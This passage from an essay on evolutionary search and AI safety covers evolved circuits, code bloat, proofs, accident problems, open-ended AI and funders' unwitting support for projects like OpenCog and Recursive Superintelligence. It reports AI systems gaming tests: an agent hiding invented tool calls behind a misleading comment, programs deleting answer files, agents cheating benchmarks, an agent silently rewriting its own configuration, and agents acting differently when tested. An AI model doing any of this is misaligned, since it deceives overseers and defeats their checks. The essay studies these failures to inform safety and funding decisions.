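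To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that froze a random cell at a constant value and left it frozen if the score didn't fall. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet freezing them made the circuit worse. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields, neither of which appears on a diagram of the logic.

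The circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon. When Thompson loaded the final population into another region of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score. But another member of the population was within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit worked over the 10°C temperature range it was exposed to during evolution, but started to make mistakes when he heated the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

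Modern chips vary in the same way. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded one hand-designed oscillator onto four supposedly identical chips. It ran at 9.37 to 9.91 million cycles a second, a spread of almost 6%. Ordinary digital designs are built to work despite such differences, but an evolved circuit may rely on them. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages, and according to Whitley and colleagues, he later created an apparatus called the "Evolvatron" to do this. Such testing can only protect against conditions that somebody thinks to include.

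Later analysis explained much of the circuit but not its core mechanism. While the input is high, every cell settles at a fixed value. When the input drops, the circuit responds according to how long it was high, although nobody could detect any activity during that time. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect. The analysis did show that the circuit is very unlikely to work for months and then fail because of slow internal drift, since each wave resets it to the same state. So an auditor can sometimes rule out a particular failure without understanding the whole design.

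### Code that does nothing

Programs evolved by genetic programming often keep growing long after their scores stop improving, which researchers call bloat. *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) reports that researchers who let their runs continue long enough found that the overwhelming majority of the code had no effect.

One explanation is that useless code protects useful code from crossover, which usually does damage. In a program of ten instructions that all matter, every crossover hits useful code. If 80% of those hits do damage, only 20% of the program's children are intact. With 90 more instructions that do nothing, only one crossover in ten hits useful code, so 92% of the children are intact. The padded program scores the same but has 4.6 times as many intact children. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017)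 traces this theory to Andrew Singleton.

Another explanation for bloat is that far more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour, so a search that has stopped improving will drift toward long ones. Researchers still have no single accepted theory, but Banzhaf and Bakurov report Walter Tackett's finding that programs grow faster under stronger selection and don't bloat at all when selection ignores fitness.

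Bloat is therefore a partial exception to the idea that breeders get only what they select for. If the protection theory is right, padding spreads because it helps a program's descendants keep their scores, even though people control all the copying and don't score programs on padding.

Banzhaf and Bakurov developed a way to remove bloat from evolved programs. Their method records what each branch of a program outputs on the training examples, then replaces a larger branch with a smaller one that gives the same outputs. On five benchmark datasets, the simplified programs were much smaller and easier to interpret than the originals.

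Simplifying a program by this method can change what it does on untested inputs. The rival polynomial from the worked example, written as x·(x·(x + 1)) + 1, contains the branch x·(x·(x + 1)), which returns 0, 0 and 2 at the three test points. The smaller branch x·(x + 1) returns the same three numbers, so the method would swap it in. The simplified program returns 7 at x = 2, while the original returns 13. Here the swap happens to produce the correct program, but in another case the method could delete an emergency stop that never triggered in training. An auditor who read one version and released the other would have checked the wrong program, so the makers should release the version they have read, after testing it again.

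### Readable code and unreadable networks

Evolved programs can also be short and clear. Banzhaf and Bakurov call genetic programming a "white-box" method, in contrast to deep neural networks, and list uses where people need to understand the result, such as classifying skin lesions and predicting how well the body absorbs a drug. Designers can encourage short programs by subtracting a penalty for length from each program's score. With a penalty of 0.01 per instruction, a program that scores 90 with 40 instructions beats one that scores 91 with 400, by 89.6 to 87. The penalty needs careful tuning because programs still bloat if it is too small, and the search settles on tiny, useless programs if it is too large.

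In LLM-guided evolution, the language model writes ordinary code, usually with comments, and the system can store each program's ancestors. An auditor can then compare a program with its parent to see what changed. The comments are less reliable than this comparison. When an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that exposed its invented tool calls, it described this in a comment as a switch to a "structured format". Reading the code may also leave most of the system unexamined, because every agent in that experiment depended on a language model, and nobody can read a language model's weights like code.

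*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) mentions two common tools for interpreting such networks. One uses statistics to attribute a network's decisions to particular neurons, and the other finds the inputs that make a given neuron respond.

Knowing what the parts of a system do is far from enough to predict what the whole will do. Thompson knew all 1,800 of his circuit's settings but couldn't explain how it kept time.

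Gradient training does not guarantee an interpretable network. Evolution strategies leave a network's structure unchanged, so the same interpretability tools should work on a network tuned by either method. Networks are harder to interpret when the search also invents new structures. Neuroscientists have still not reverse-engineered the brain, whose architecture evolved. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that interpretability tools often need manual work and suit only particular kinds of network. They want methods that could analyse an unfamiliar architecture automatically.

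### What a proof can cover

If a program is ordinary code, its makers may be able to prove that it has certain properties. A formal proof derives a property from the code in small logical steps, and a computer can check every step. It might show that the program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such proofs can take a great deal of work. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took 20 person-years.

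Tests combined with knowledge of the code can sometimes support a claim about every input, which tests alone can't do. In the worked example, three correct answers didn't distinguish x² + x + 1 from its rival. Suppose an auditor reads the evolved program and establishes that it is a polynomial with no power of x above the third. The difference between the program and the target is then also such a polynomial, so it can equal zero at no more than three values of x unless it is zero everywhere. A correct answer at a fourth value of x would therefore prove the program right for every x.

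Proofs could be especially useful for narrow guarantees, such as that a candidate never deletes a file, opens a network connection or alters its evaluator. A system that ran only candidates proven never to delete a file would have stopped the GenProg program that deleted the files containing the correct answers.

A proof covers only the stated property. A proof that a sorting program's output is always in order would have succeeded even for the GenProg program that returned an empty list. The property must also require the output to contain exactly the items in the input. If a search rewards candidates for provably meeting a specification, it can exploit a poorly written specification just as it exploits a poorly written test.

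Proofs also rely on a description of the machine. A proof that treated Thompson's cells as ideal logic gates would have led to the false conclusion that the disconnected cells couldn't affect the circuit's behavior.

The hardest part of verifying a general AI is stating which property to prove. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare such a system with a toaster, whose designer only has to picture bread and a heating element. A general AI would act in situations that nobody had pictured, so no list of permitted actions would be enough. People want its actions to have no harmful consequences, but consequences depend on the world as well as the code. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that its makers would have to verify what the system is trying to do, which a proof that it never crashes wouldn't show.

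### Five kinds of accident

Developers who can't understand or prove enough about a system can restrict the search that produces it. Lehman applies five standard accident problems from AI safety to an office-cleaning robot with an evolved controller.

| Problem | What could happen in the office | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The robot reaches the mess but knocks over a vase on the way | Penalise changes to the surroundings, or let people choose which robots to breed |
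| Reward hacking | The robot scores a point for each mess it cleans, so it makes new ones | Revise the fitness function, or add human demonstrations |
| Scalable oversight | A person only glances at the room, so hiding dirt under a rug scores well | Combine cheap scores with occasional careful inspections |
| Safe exploration | The robot breaks vases before it learns not to | Use gentler mutations, or have an overseer block dangerous actions |
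| Distributional shift | The robot meets a situation unlike any in training | Vary the training conditions, or hand control to a known safe controller |

Safe exploration is particularly difficult for evolution because a mutated copy of a safe robot may be unsafe. If 2% of mutations produce a dangerous controller, a run with 100 new robots in each of 50 generations will include about 100 dangerous ones. A fitness function that correctly penalises every accident would not prevent this, because the penalty comes after the accident. Testing controllers in a simulation that caught 95% of the dangerous ones would still leave about five. Lehman suspects that nobody can solve the problem without human oversight. Learning what is unsafe seems to require an accurate model of the world, labelled examples of everything that can go wrong, or a person ready to intervene.

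Evolutionary roboticists can miss the problem of distributional shift because they often test a robot only in the situations in which it evolved. They may have little idea how it would behave elsewhere. Lehman suggests adding deep holes or fragile objects to the standard mazes and evolving robots that avoid them, but he does not run such tests in his paper. He also leaves open whether evolution creates safety problems that other kinds of machine learning don't have.

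### Control and creativity

All five problems assume that the designer wants something definite, such as a clean office, but the designer of an open-ended search wants surprises. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the designer hopes for, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. Someone who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy directly. Someone who hopes that open-ended search will produce intelligence has to guess which conditions will lead to it, as survival and reproduction did in nature. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't choose the products.

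Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the right balance between preventing harm and making progress, but they illustrate the tension with two imaginary societies. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, so they make many discoveries, including new weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists may study and share, which prevents some harm but also much of the progress.

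The biological record is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations and kept them under control, which suggests that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. But an attempt to increase honey production created "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia escaped human control and did great ecological damage without solving the intended problem.

Ecoffet and colleagues also question whether a system should always keep its intended goal. Most of what people value, including love, justice and art, came from humans pursuing things other than reproduction, and would not exist if humans had stayed strictly aligned with evolution's "goal". This is a fair point about humans, but people approve of the outcome because they are the ones who changed goals. A developer is in evolution's position, and an AI that abandoned its intended goal might pursue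 something that people find worthless or harmful. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that safety may depend on whether the agents would share human values or respect people's moral worth. They think this is more likely if there are objective moral truths that a reasoning agent could discover, but philosophers dispute whether such truths exist.

They propose experiments to test how far designers can steer such a search. One would split a run into several copies with different random seeds and measure how far they diverge. Another would look for as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that hits a wall. They offer "few confident recommendations" because the evidence is thin.

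### Safety checks that expire

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) state the problem more formally in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable. The products are novel if an observer who stops watching at some moment will always find some later ones harder to predict, and learnable if watching for longer improves the observer's predictions. A safety check may therefore become outdated, because later products may not resemble the ones that passed it.

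| | Ordinary AI safety | Open-ended AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fixed or explicitly stated | Emerges from the process |
| Evaluation | Once or at intervals | Continuous |
| Typical failures | Reward hacking, misstated goals | Drifting values, cascading failures |
| Constraints | Fixed rules and filters | Rules that adapt as the system changes |
| Tracing a fault | Often possible to reproduce | Hard to reproduce or attribute |
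| Response | Roll back or retrain | Intervene early and stop the run |

Current systems don't fit entirely within one column. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its own code, but its benchmark is fixed, and people could use its archive to return to an earlier version.

A case from Sheth and colleagues shows why continuous evaluation matters. An agent running on the OpenClaw software reportedly scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. The case did not involve evolutionary selection, but a check on the day of installation would have missed the change.

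The paper's broader claims are weaker. Sheth and colleagues treat unpredictability as a danger in itself, but people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves but had good reason to expect them to lead toward a win. Sheth and colleagues also describe speed, novelty and safety as an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. They don't prove this, and it seems too strong. A faster computer could speed up a search for matrix-multiplication programs inside a sealed test environment without making it less safe.

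Their proposed measures include:

- human oversight, with cheap monitors that refer suspicious cases to more capable ones
- limits on exploration, such as staying close to behaviour already known to be safe
- budgets for how complex or novel each new product may be
- alignment training that continues as the system changes
- benchmarks and adversarial tests that evolve along with it

Sheth and colleagues present these as research directions and test none of them. Other researchers have tried a few related measures on a small scale. Continuous monitoring worked in Avida, where Ofria tracked replication rates along every line of descent. Hiding the checking code from agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine made one kind of cheating less frequent but didn't stop it. Length penalties, a simple form of complexity budget, limit bloat, but that isn't a test of safety. Ecoffet and colleagues cite an experiment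 in which human guidance made a search for novelty more efficient, but note that nobody had yet checked whether it made the results safer. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods for continued alignment training were mostly designed for bounded tasks. Objective selection criteria and control over copying are so far supported mainly by argument and mathematical models.

The paper is unclear about how much delay it calls for. Sheth and colleagues first write that developers must address the risks "before further development", but later deny that they want to constrain open-ended research broadly. The evidence better supports the milder position. A sealed experiment is often the only way to learn whether a safeguard works, and it is much less risky than releasing agents that keep changing.

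### Using evolution to find faults

Evolutionary search can also make other systems safer. Its tendency to find gaps that nobody anticipated, which causes problems when it is used to design a system, is useful for testing one. Lehman describes a search that found, in a single run, a varied set of images that a neural network confidently misidentified. Another used genetic programming and a search for novelty to expose hidden behaviour in a robot's navigation system and a car's door-lock controller. Sheth and colleagues point to similar work on language models, in which an open-ended search generates varied prompts that provoke bad behaviour.

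Such a search can be far more efficient than random testing. For example, a controller might fail only when 20 on/off switches are all in particular positions, which is one combination in about a million. Ten thousand random tests would have roughly a 1% chance of finding it. If moving each switch to its failure position brings the controller measurably closer to failure, a search can change one switch at a time, keep the changes that help, and find the fault within 21 tests.

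This search works only if the controller shows signs of trouble before it fails. A fault triggered only by an exact date or password gives no such signs, so the search is no better than guessing. Any failure the search finds is real, and people can reproduce and fix it. But if the search finds nothing, the system may be sound, or it may have faults that give no warning.

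## How funders and researchers can support this work without knowing it

An evolutionary search that finds faults in a door-lock controller can also design the controller itself if somebody changes the fitness function. Funding that makes the search better at testing therefore also makes it better at design. Many general tools have this property, and it is usually not a concern.

A funder can unknowingly bring evolved general AI closer, which is a problem if it is as dangerous as its critics think. The funder may not realise that a project uses evolutionary search, that the same tool could help to build general AI, or that anyone considers this dangerous. A funder who reads the proposal carefully should learn the method, but often can't tell how the tool will eventually be used.

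### Grants under another name

People often describe evolutionary search by what it is used for. GenProg repairs programs, Avida is used to study evolution, and AlphaEvolve helps schedule data centres. A funder who supported any of these projects for that purpose would have received the work it paid for.

*The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, describes ShinkaEvolve, the company's open-source framework for evolving programs. ShinkaEvolve solved difficult optimisation problems with only 150 samples, and it also found a new way to balance the work among the specialised sub-networks of a language model. A grant labelled as optimisation research would therefore have helped to improve AI as well.

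Another Sakana AI project, Digital Red Queen, is a collaboration with MIT. Language models write programs that fight one another in a game called Core War, and each side evolves in response to the other. One funder might reasonably class this as artificial life and another as research on games. Sakana AI sees it as a foundation for cybersecurity, with agents that evolve to discover, exploit and repair software flaws.

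The company lists all of this as progress toward "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves the way AI is made. It also openly reports failures, including agents that find shortcuts around their constraints. Nothing suggests that its backers misunderstood this. But a funder who received a proposal for just one of these projects might never see the rest of the list.

### Code that anyone can reuse

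An evolved design usually solves one problem, but anyone with the search program can apply it to another. Open release makes this much easier.

In October 2026 the startup Recursive Superintelligence released Flint, a coding model that runs on a laptop. *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the licence lets anyone use and change the model, and that the company says Flint writes more than 125 tokens (chunks of text) a second on a MacBook Pro. At 125 tokens a second, a candidate program of 2,000 tokens would take 16 seconds to write, so 150 candidates would take 40 minutes, plus the time to read prompts and score the results.

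Someone with a laptop could therefore combine Flint with ShinkaEvolve and run a small LLM-guided search without an account at any AI company. Neither the developers nor their funders would know about it. Such a search is very unlikely to produce general AI, and most people who ran one would probably want faster code. The example shows only how little funders can learn about how the tools they fund are later used.

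### Safety projects that also add capability

A safety project can improve the abilities it is meant to control. Researchers at Anthropic had AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. This stands in for the problem people will face if they have to train AI more capable than themselves.

The score is the share of the gap between the two models that the training closed. If the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly and the strong one could reach 80%, a score of 0.23 means 64.6% and a score of 0.97 means 79.4%. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23 at best. Nine automated researchers reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

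The agents also cheated in ways their makers hadn't foreseen. Anthropic doesn't describe the project as evolutionary, but it does describe the agents as "hill-climbing", which means repeatedly building on changes that raise a score. It concluded that automated research is already practical wherever people can grade the outcome, which is a result about capability as much as safety. It also released a sandbox environment for others to use. A donor who had supported the project purely as alignment research would have paid for capability research too, although Anthropic didn't hide this in its published account.

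Sakana AI's DiscoPOP is a clearer case of evolution. In 2024 the company and researchers at Oxford and Cambridge used a language model in an evolutionary loop to invent a preference-optimisation algorithm related to DPO. Safety researchers use such algorithms to make models behave as people want, and companies use them to make products more useful, so a funder can't easily support one use without supporting the other.

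Support can also reach this work through a long and unpredictable chain of events. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, the Singularity Institute's main donor, who became the company's first investor. DeepMind, by then part of Google, announced AlphaEvolve in 2025. It would be unreasonable to blame AlphaEvolve on the introduction, which happened about 15 years earlier and had no particular connection with evolution.

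### The Singularity Institute and OpenCog

The Singularity Institute once paid for a general AI project that included an evolutionary component. Campos and Schiff report that the Institute first aimed to speed up the development of general AI and began working on the technology's dangers in 2005. By then Yudkowsky had written "Evolution is Not Safe".

The Singularity Institute announced in its newsletter, *February 2008 Update* (2008), that it was sponsoring OpenCog, an open-source framework for building general AI. Ben Goertzel, the Institute's Director of Research, led the project and also ran Novamente, the AI company whose software OpenCog grew out of. According to OpenCog's wiki, *The Open Cognition Project*, the Institute had started paying a full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time developer, Joel Pitt, that January.

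The wiki lists MOSES (meta-optimizing semantic evolutionary search) among OpenCog's plug-ins. MOSES evolves programs by starting from a promising one, identifying where it could change, searching over combinations of those changes, and building the next round on the best results.

The newsletter mentions plug-in "cognitive algorithms" but not MOSES or evolution, so a donor who read only that wouldn't have learned about either. The Institute probably knew about both, since its Director of Research ran the project. It is unclear whether anyone there connected MOSES with Yudkowsky's warning before the developers were paid.

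The Institute wrote that the ethics of open-source general AI deserved "serious analysis" and that the risks would grow with the system's intelligence, but it expected early versions to fall far short of general AI. It also reported the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's view that a broad community of developers could provide oversight that a small team could not.

The amount it spent is also unclear. An outside review of the Institute's tax filings, *SIAI* (2011), gives no figure for OpenCog and recommends itemising programme costs in more detail. According to interview notes published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), the Institute's full-time staff earned between $36,000 and $80,000 a year. If Gama earned a salary in that range in 2008 and Pitt half as much, the two would have cost between $54,000 and $120,000 a year. This is a rough guess, but spending that much would have been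 a serious commitment for an organisation whose three largest donors gave $323,000 in 2007.

Other money reached OpenCog through programmes with broader purposes. Google paid eleven students to write free software for the project in the summer of 2008. LittleSis, a database of links between people and organisations, lists Hong Kong government grants that came through the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. These funders were more plausibly unwitting than the Institute, because the people who set up a student programming scheme may never look closely at each project. But OpenCog stated its aims openly, and it is unclear how many of the students, if any, worked on MOSES.

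In an October 2010 essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Goertzel wrote that the Singularity Institute and Novamente had "seed-funded" OpenCog and that the Singularity Institute's support was instrumental in getting it started. By his account, the relationship faded after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as the Singularity Institute's leader and the organization decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. Goertzel gave up his title, under which he had directed only OpenCog research, but stayed on as an adviser.

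The essay mainly attacked what Goertzel called the Institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds advanced general AI without something close to a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He accepted that general AI could wipe out humanity but denied that anyone had shown this to be likely. He doubted that a small error in copying human values would be fatal, because those values have changed a great deal and taken many forms. He also expected AI to approach human ability gradually, which would give people time to learn from weaker systems.

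He doubted that a proof of safety was possible, because it would depend on physical theories that scientists might later revise, and because nobody can state "friendliness" precisely enough to prove anything about it. He also thought that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. He proposed instead to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study how they behave, and then decide together whether to continue or pause. In his view, halting development would also lead to deaths, because advanced AI could help cure diseases.

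The history of evolutionary search partly supports Goertzel. Much of what researchers know about evolved cheating comes from experiments with weak systems, and Ofria learned about his organisms' deception by running Avida, not by reasoning about it in advance. But the same experiment is a problem for Goertzel's plan, because people can draw the wrong lessons from early systems that behave differently when tested. The essay doesn't discuss evolution, so it doesn't settle whether MOSES deserved special concern.

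The Institute also did not come to regard all work on evolution as suspect. In their 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that evolutionary theorists study how to prevent dangerous evolution among emulated human brains.

OpenCog never produced a general AI, and there is no sign that MOSES did serious harm. The episode is best described as an organisation knowingly supporting general AI after its best-known researcher had warned against one of the methods involved.

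### Investors who knew, and investors who may not have asked

Recursive Superintelligence, the company behind Flint, has raised far more money than OpenCog did, and at least some of its investors knew about its evolutionary roots. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) describes a startup with fewer than 30 people that hopes to reach superintelligence through self-improving AI. Its co-founders include Richard Socher, the chief executive, and Jeff Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms.

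GV explained why it co-led the investment in *Recursive Superintelligence*. It described the company's design as "inspired by biological and cultural evolution" and noted that four employees had written the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with Clune. Amplify Partners, another investor, praised Clune's work on evolutionary algorithms in *announcing our investment in recursive super intelligence*. These investors may have misjudged the risk, but they must have known that the method drew on evolutionary algorithms.

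In a talk titled *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) describes the company's research system, the Eureka Machine, as inspired by evolution. That description is vague, so the details matter more. The machine proposes ideas, tests them and uses the results to decide what to try next. According to the company's report of the same title, it runs many lines of research at once and combines promising branches. This amounts to variation, scoring and selective reuse, with something like crossover, so it is fair to call it LLM-guided evolution.

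The Eureka Machine worked on Flint's data, training recipes, supporting code and model structure. The network's weights presumably came from gradient training, as with nearly all language models, and Recursive had people working alongside its agents. Flint therefore isn't an evolved mind in the sense that the early critics feared. The process that produced it was a partial version of the search over training scripts that Zhang and colleagues had envisaged.

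People seem to control the scoring for now. In *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Socher says the company defines the rewards and the environments in which its AI will "co-evolve and self-improve". In GV's less reassuring description, the system learns to write its own benchmarks. Perhaps GV was describing the long-term plan, while Socher was describing what the company does now.

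BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports attempts by the system to cheat on all three of the company's first benchmarks. Some of its programs stored earlier outputs or exploited the way the test measured time. The company responded with stricter automatic checks and revised the evaluator with help from people and AI.

Other investors have put large sums into companies with similar aims. *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) covers a startup founded by two former Anthropic researchers. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers a startup founded by former leaders of Google's AI work that plans to build AI that runs experiments.

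A phrase such as "AI that improves AI" could describe a system that reasons carefully about one change at a time or one that breeds thousands of variants and keeps the best. An investor who asks only whether the system would work could fund either kind. We don't know whether anyone has invested in evolutionary search this way.

### Five questions about an imaginary grant

Suppose a foundation receives a hypothetical proposal called "Evolving Cooperative AI Agents", for a $200,000 project that would put 200 agents through simulated markets in groups of four. The agents use the same language model but have different instructions. Another model rewrites the instructions of the agents in the most successful groups to produce the next generation, and the run lasts for 50 generations. The foundation regards this as safety research because people will want AI agents to cooperate.

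A funder should first ask what the search selects for. Suppose the applicants plan to score each group of agents by its earnings. An honest group might earn 400 points, while a group that secretly fixes prices earns 600 and its customers lose 250. The search would then favor groups whose members cooperate to fix prices. If the applicants subtracted customers' losses from the score, the price-fixing group would score 350 and the honest group would win.

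The search may also select for abilities barely related to cooperation, so answering this first question fully would include testing the agents on unrelated office work before and after the run. If cooperation rose from 60% of games to 66% while success at office work rose from 30% to 45%, the foundation would have paid mainly for more capable agents.

It also matters who controls copying. If the applicants' program makes every copy, the run produces at most 10,000 agents and people can count them. That limit no longer applies if agents are allowed to start helpers that inherit their instructions. This would be a small step toward what Müller and colleagues warned about in *PNAS*, where breeding gives way to an ecosystem.

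The foundation also needs to know whether the objective is open-ended. If the run uses 20 fixed markets, reviewers can examine them all beforehand. If a language model keeps inventing new markets, an early review soon goes out of date, so the applicants should pause for another review every ten generations or so.

The applicants' release plans matter too. Other researchers need the markets and the results to check the work. The search program is easier to repurpose, because anyone could change its goal from "earnings" to "passwords stolen". But if it does no more than ShinkaEvolve, which is already free to download, withholding it would achieve little. The applicants have a better reason to withhold evolved instructions that make agents unusually good at price-fixing.

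Finally, the foundation should agree in advance on a result that would stop the work. It might run 200 games that look like tests and 200 that look like ordinary use. If agents behaved honestly in 95% of the first group and 70% of the second, the gap would be about seven times its standard error, too large to be due to chance. The applicants will want the project to continue, so somebody else should make this comparison.

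The foundation can do all of this without deciding whether evolutionary search will produce general AI. An applicant could answer in one page, and a proposal to evolve antenna shapes would need only a line or two.

### Whether California's and New York's laws apply

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a "frontier model", which it defines as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and also puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

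A small group that evolves programs with someone else's language model would almost certainly fall outside both laws, because it isn't training a model. Even if the laws counted the computation needed to run the model, the group would stay far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to process it. If the model reads and writes 100,000 tokens for each candidate program, each candidate takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, and the group would need about five billion candidates to reach the threshold.

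Tuning a model's weights by evolution strategies is closer to training, and SB 53 counts fine-tuning. Suppose a group tunes a model with 7 billion weights for 500 rounds, and in each round, each of 30 copies writes 200 answers of 1,000 tokens. The total is about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than one two-millionth of the threshold. The computing power used to train the original model shouldn't change this, because SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use.

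Even a well-funded company can fall below these thresholds. Flint uses 2.5 billion of its 40 billion weights for each token. Its training would have needed nearly 7,000 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token. That is far more than any developer is known to have used. Recursive's $650 million is investment, so it doesn't count toward the revenue threshold. A larger model could bring the company under the laws later.

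Both laws set thresholds based on the size of a model and the income of its developer, so they don't address how a search selects or copies its candidates. Sakana AI expects self-improvement to work with modest computing power. If the company is right, evolutionary methods could become powerful without reaching these thresholds.

The company that supplies the underlying model may still have duties, and it can refuse to serve a customer if it has concerns about the project. If the model was downloaded, no supplier can see the project. But lowering the thresholds enough to cover small evolutionary projects would also cover students using the same methods to improve a timetable.

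### The case against screening

Most evolutionary computation is harmless engineering, so a screen for dangerous projects would mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose funders receive 10,000 proposals that use evolutionary computation, and ten deserve real concern. A screen that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag about 509 proposals, only nine of them correctly. At two days per review, experts would need more than four working years to review them all.

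Asking a few factual questions first would reduce this burden. If that lowered the false alarm rate to 0.5%, experts would spend around six months reviewing about 59 proposals. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a screen should look for open objectives or agents that can copy themselves, and ignore the word "evolutionary". A search for that word would also miss applicants who call the same thing "self-improvement".

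The urgency may also be lower than the investments suggest. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, September 2026) reviewed the field and found that existing systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at improving themselves. But they haven't shown unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

Refusing money may only move the work elsewhere. In a discussion of *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, one commenter compares the problem to dealing cards until the ace of spades turns up, because persuading one researcher to stop still leaves the next. Another adds that halting risky projects brings only a modest delay unless nearly every researcher agrees to stop.

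How much stopping one group delays a dangerous result depends on how many groups are working on the problem. Suppose 20 groups each have a 1% chance per year of reaching that result. The average wait is about five years, and stopping one group adds about three months. If there are only two groups, each with a 10% chance per year, stopping one adds five years. In both cases, there is no delay if the group finds another funder straight away.

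Socher told Lichtenberg that a general pause would mainly help whichever company was already ahead, and that other countries wouldn't slow down until they were leading. He also expects companies to switch off misaligned AI because it would lose them money. He has an obvious commercial interest in making these arguments, and as Lichtenberg points out, the last one assumes that people can still switch the AI off.

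The strongest practical objection is that no well-documented case exists of a funder unknowingly supporting evolutionary search that later caused serious harm. OpenCog's main sponsor could easily have found out what it was paying for, and Recursive's lead investor advertised the connection with evolution. The funders behind Google's student programme and the Hong Kong grants may have known less about the work they supported, but nobody has shown that harm followed from it. Unwitting support is possible because labels are vague and code is easily shared, but harm from it is so far hypothetical.

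That record is a much stronger reason to ask applicants a few questions than to turn them away. Refusal also has a downside for safety, because a foundation that rejects the cooperative-agents project loses its say over when the work should stop, and the next funder may not ask for a stopping rule.
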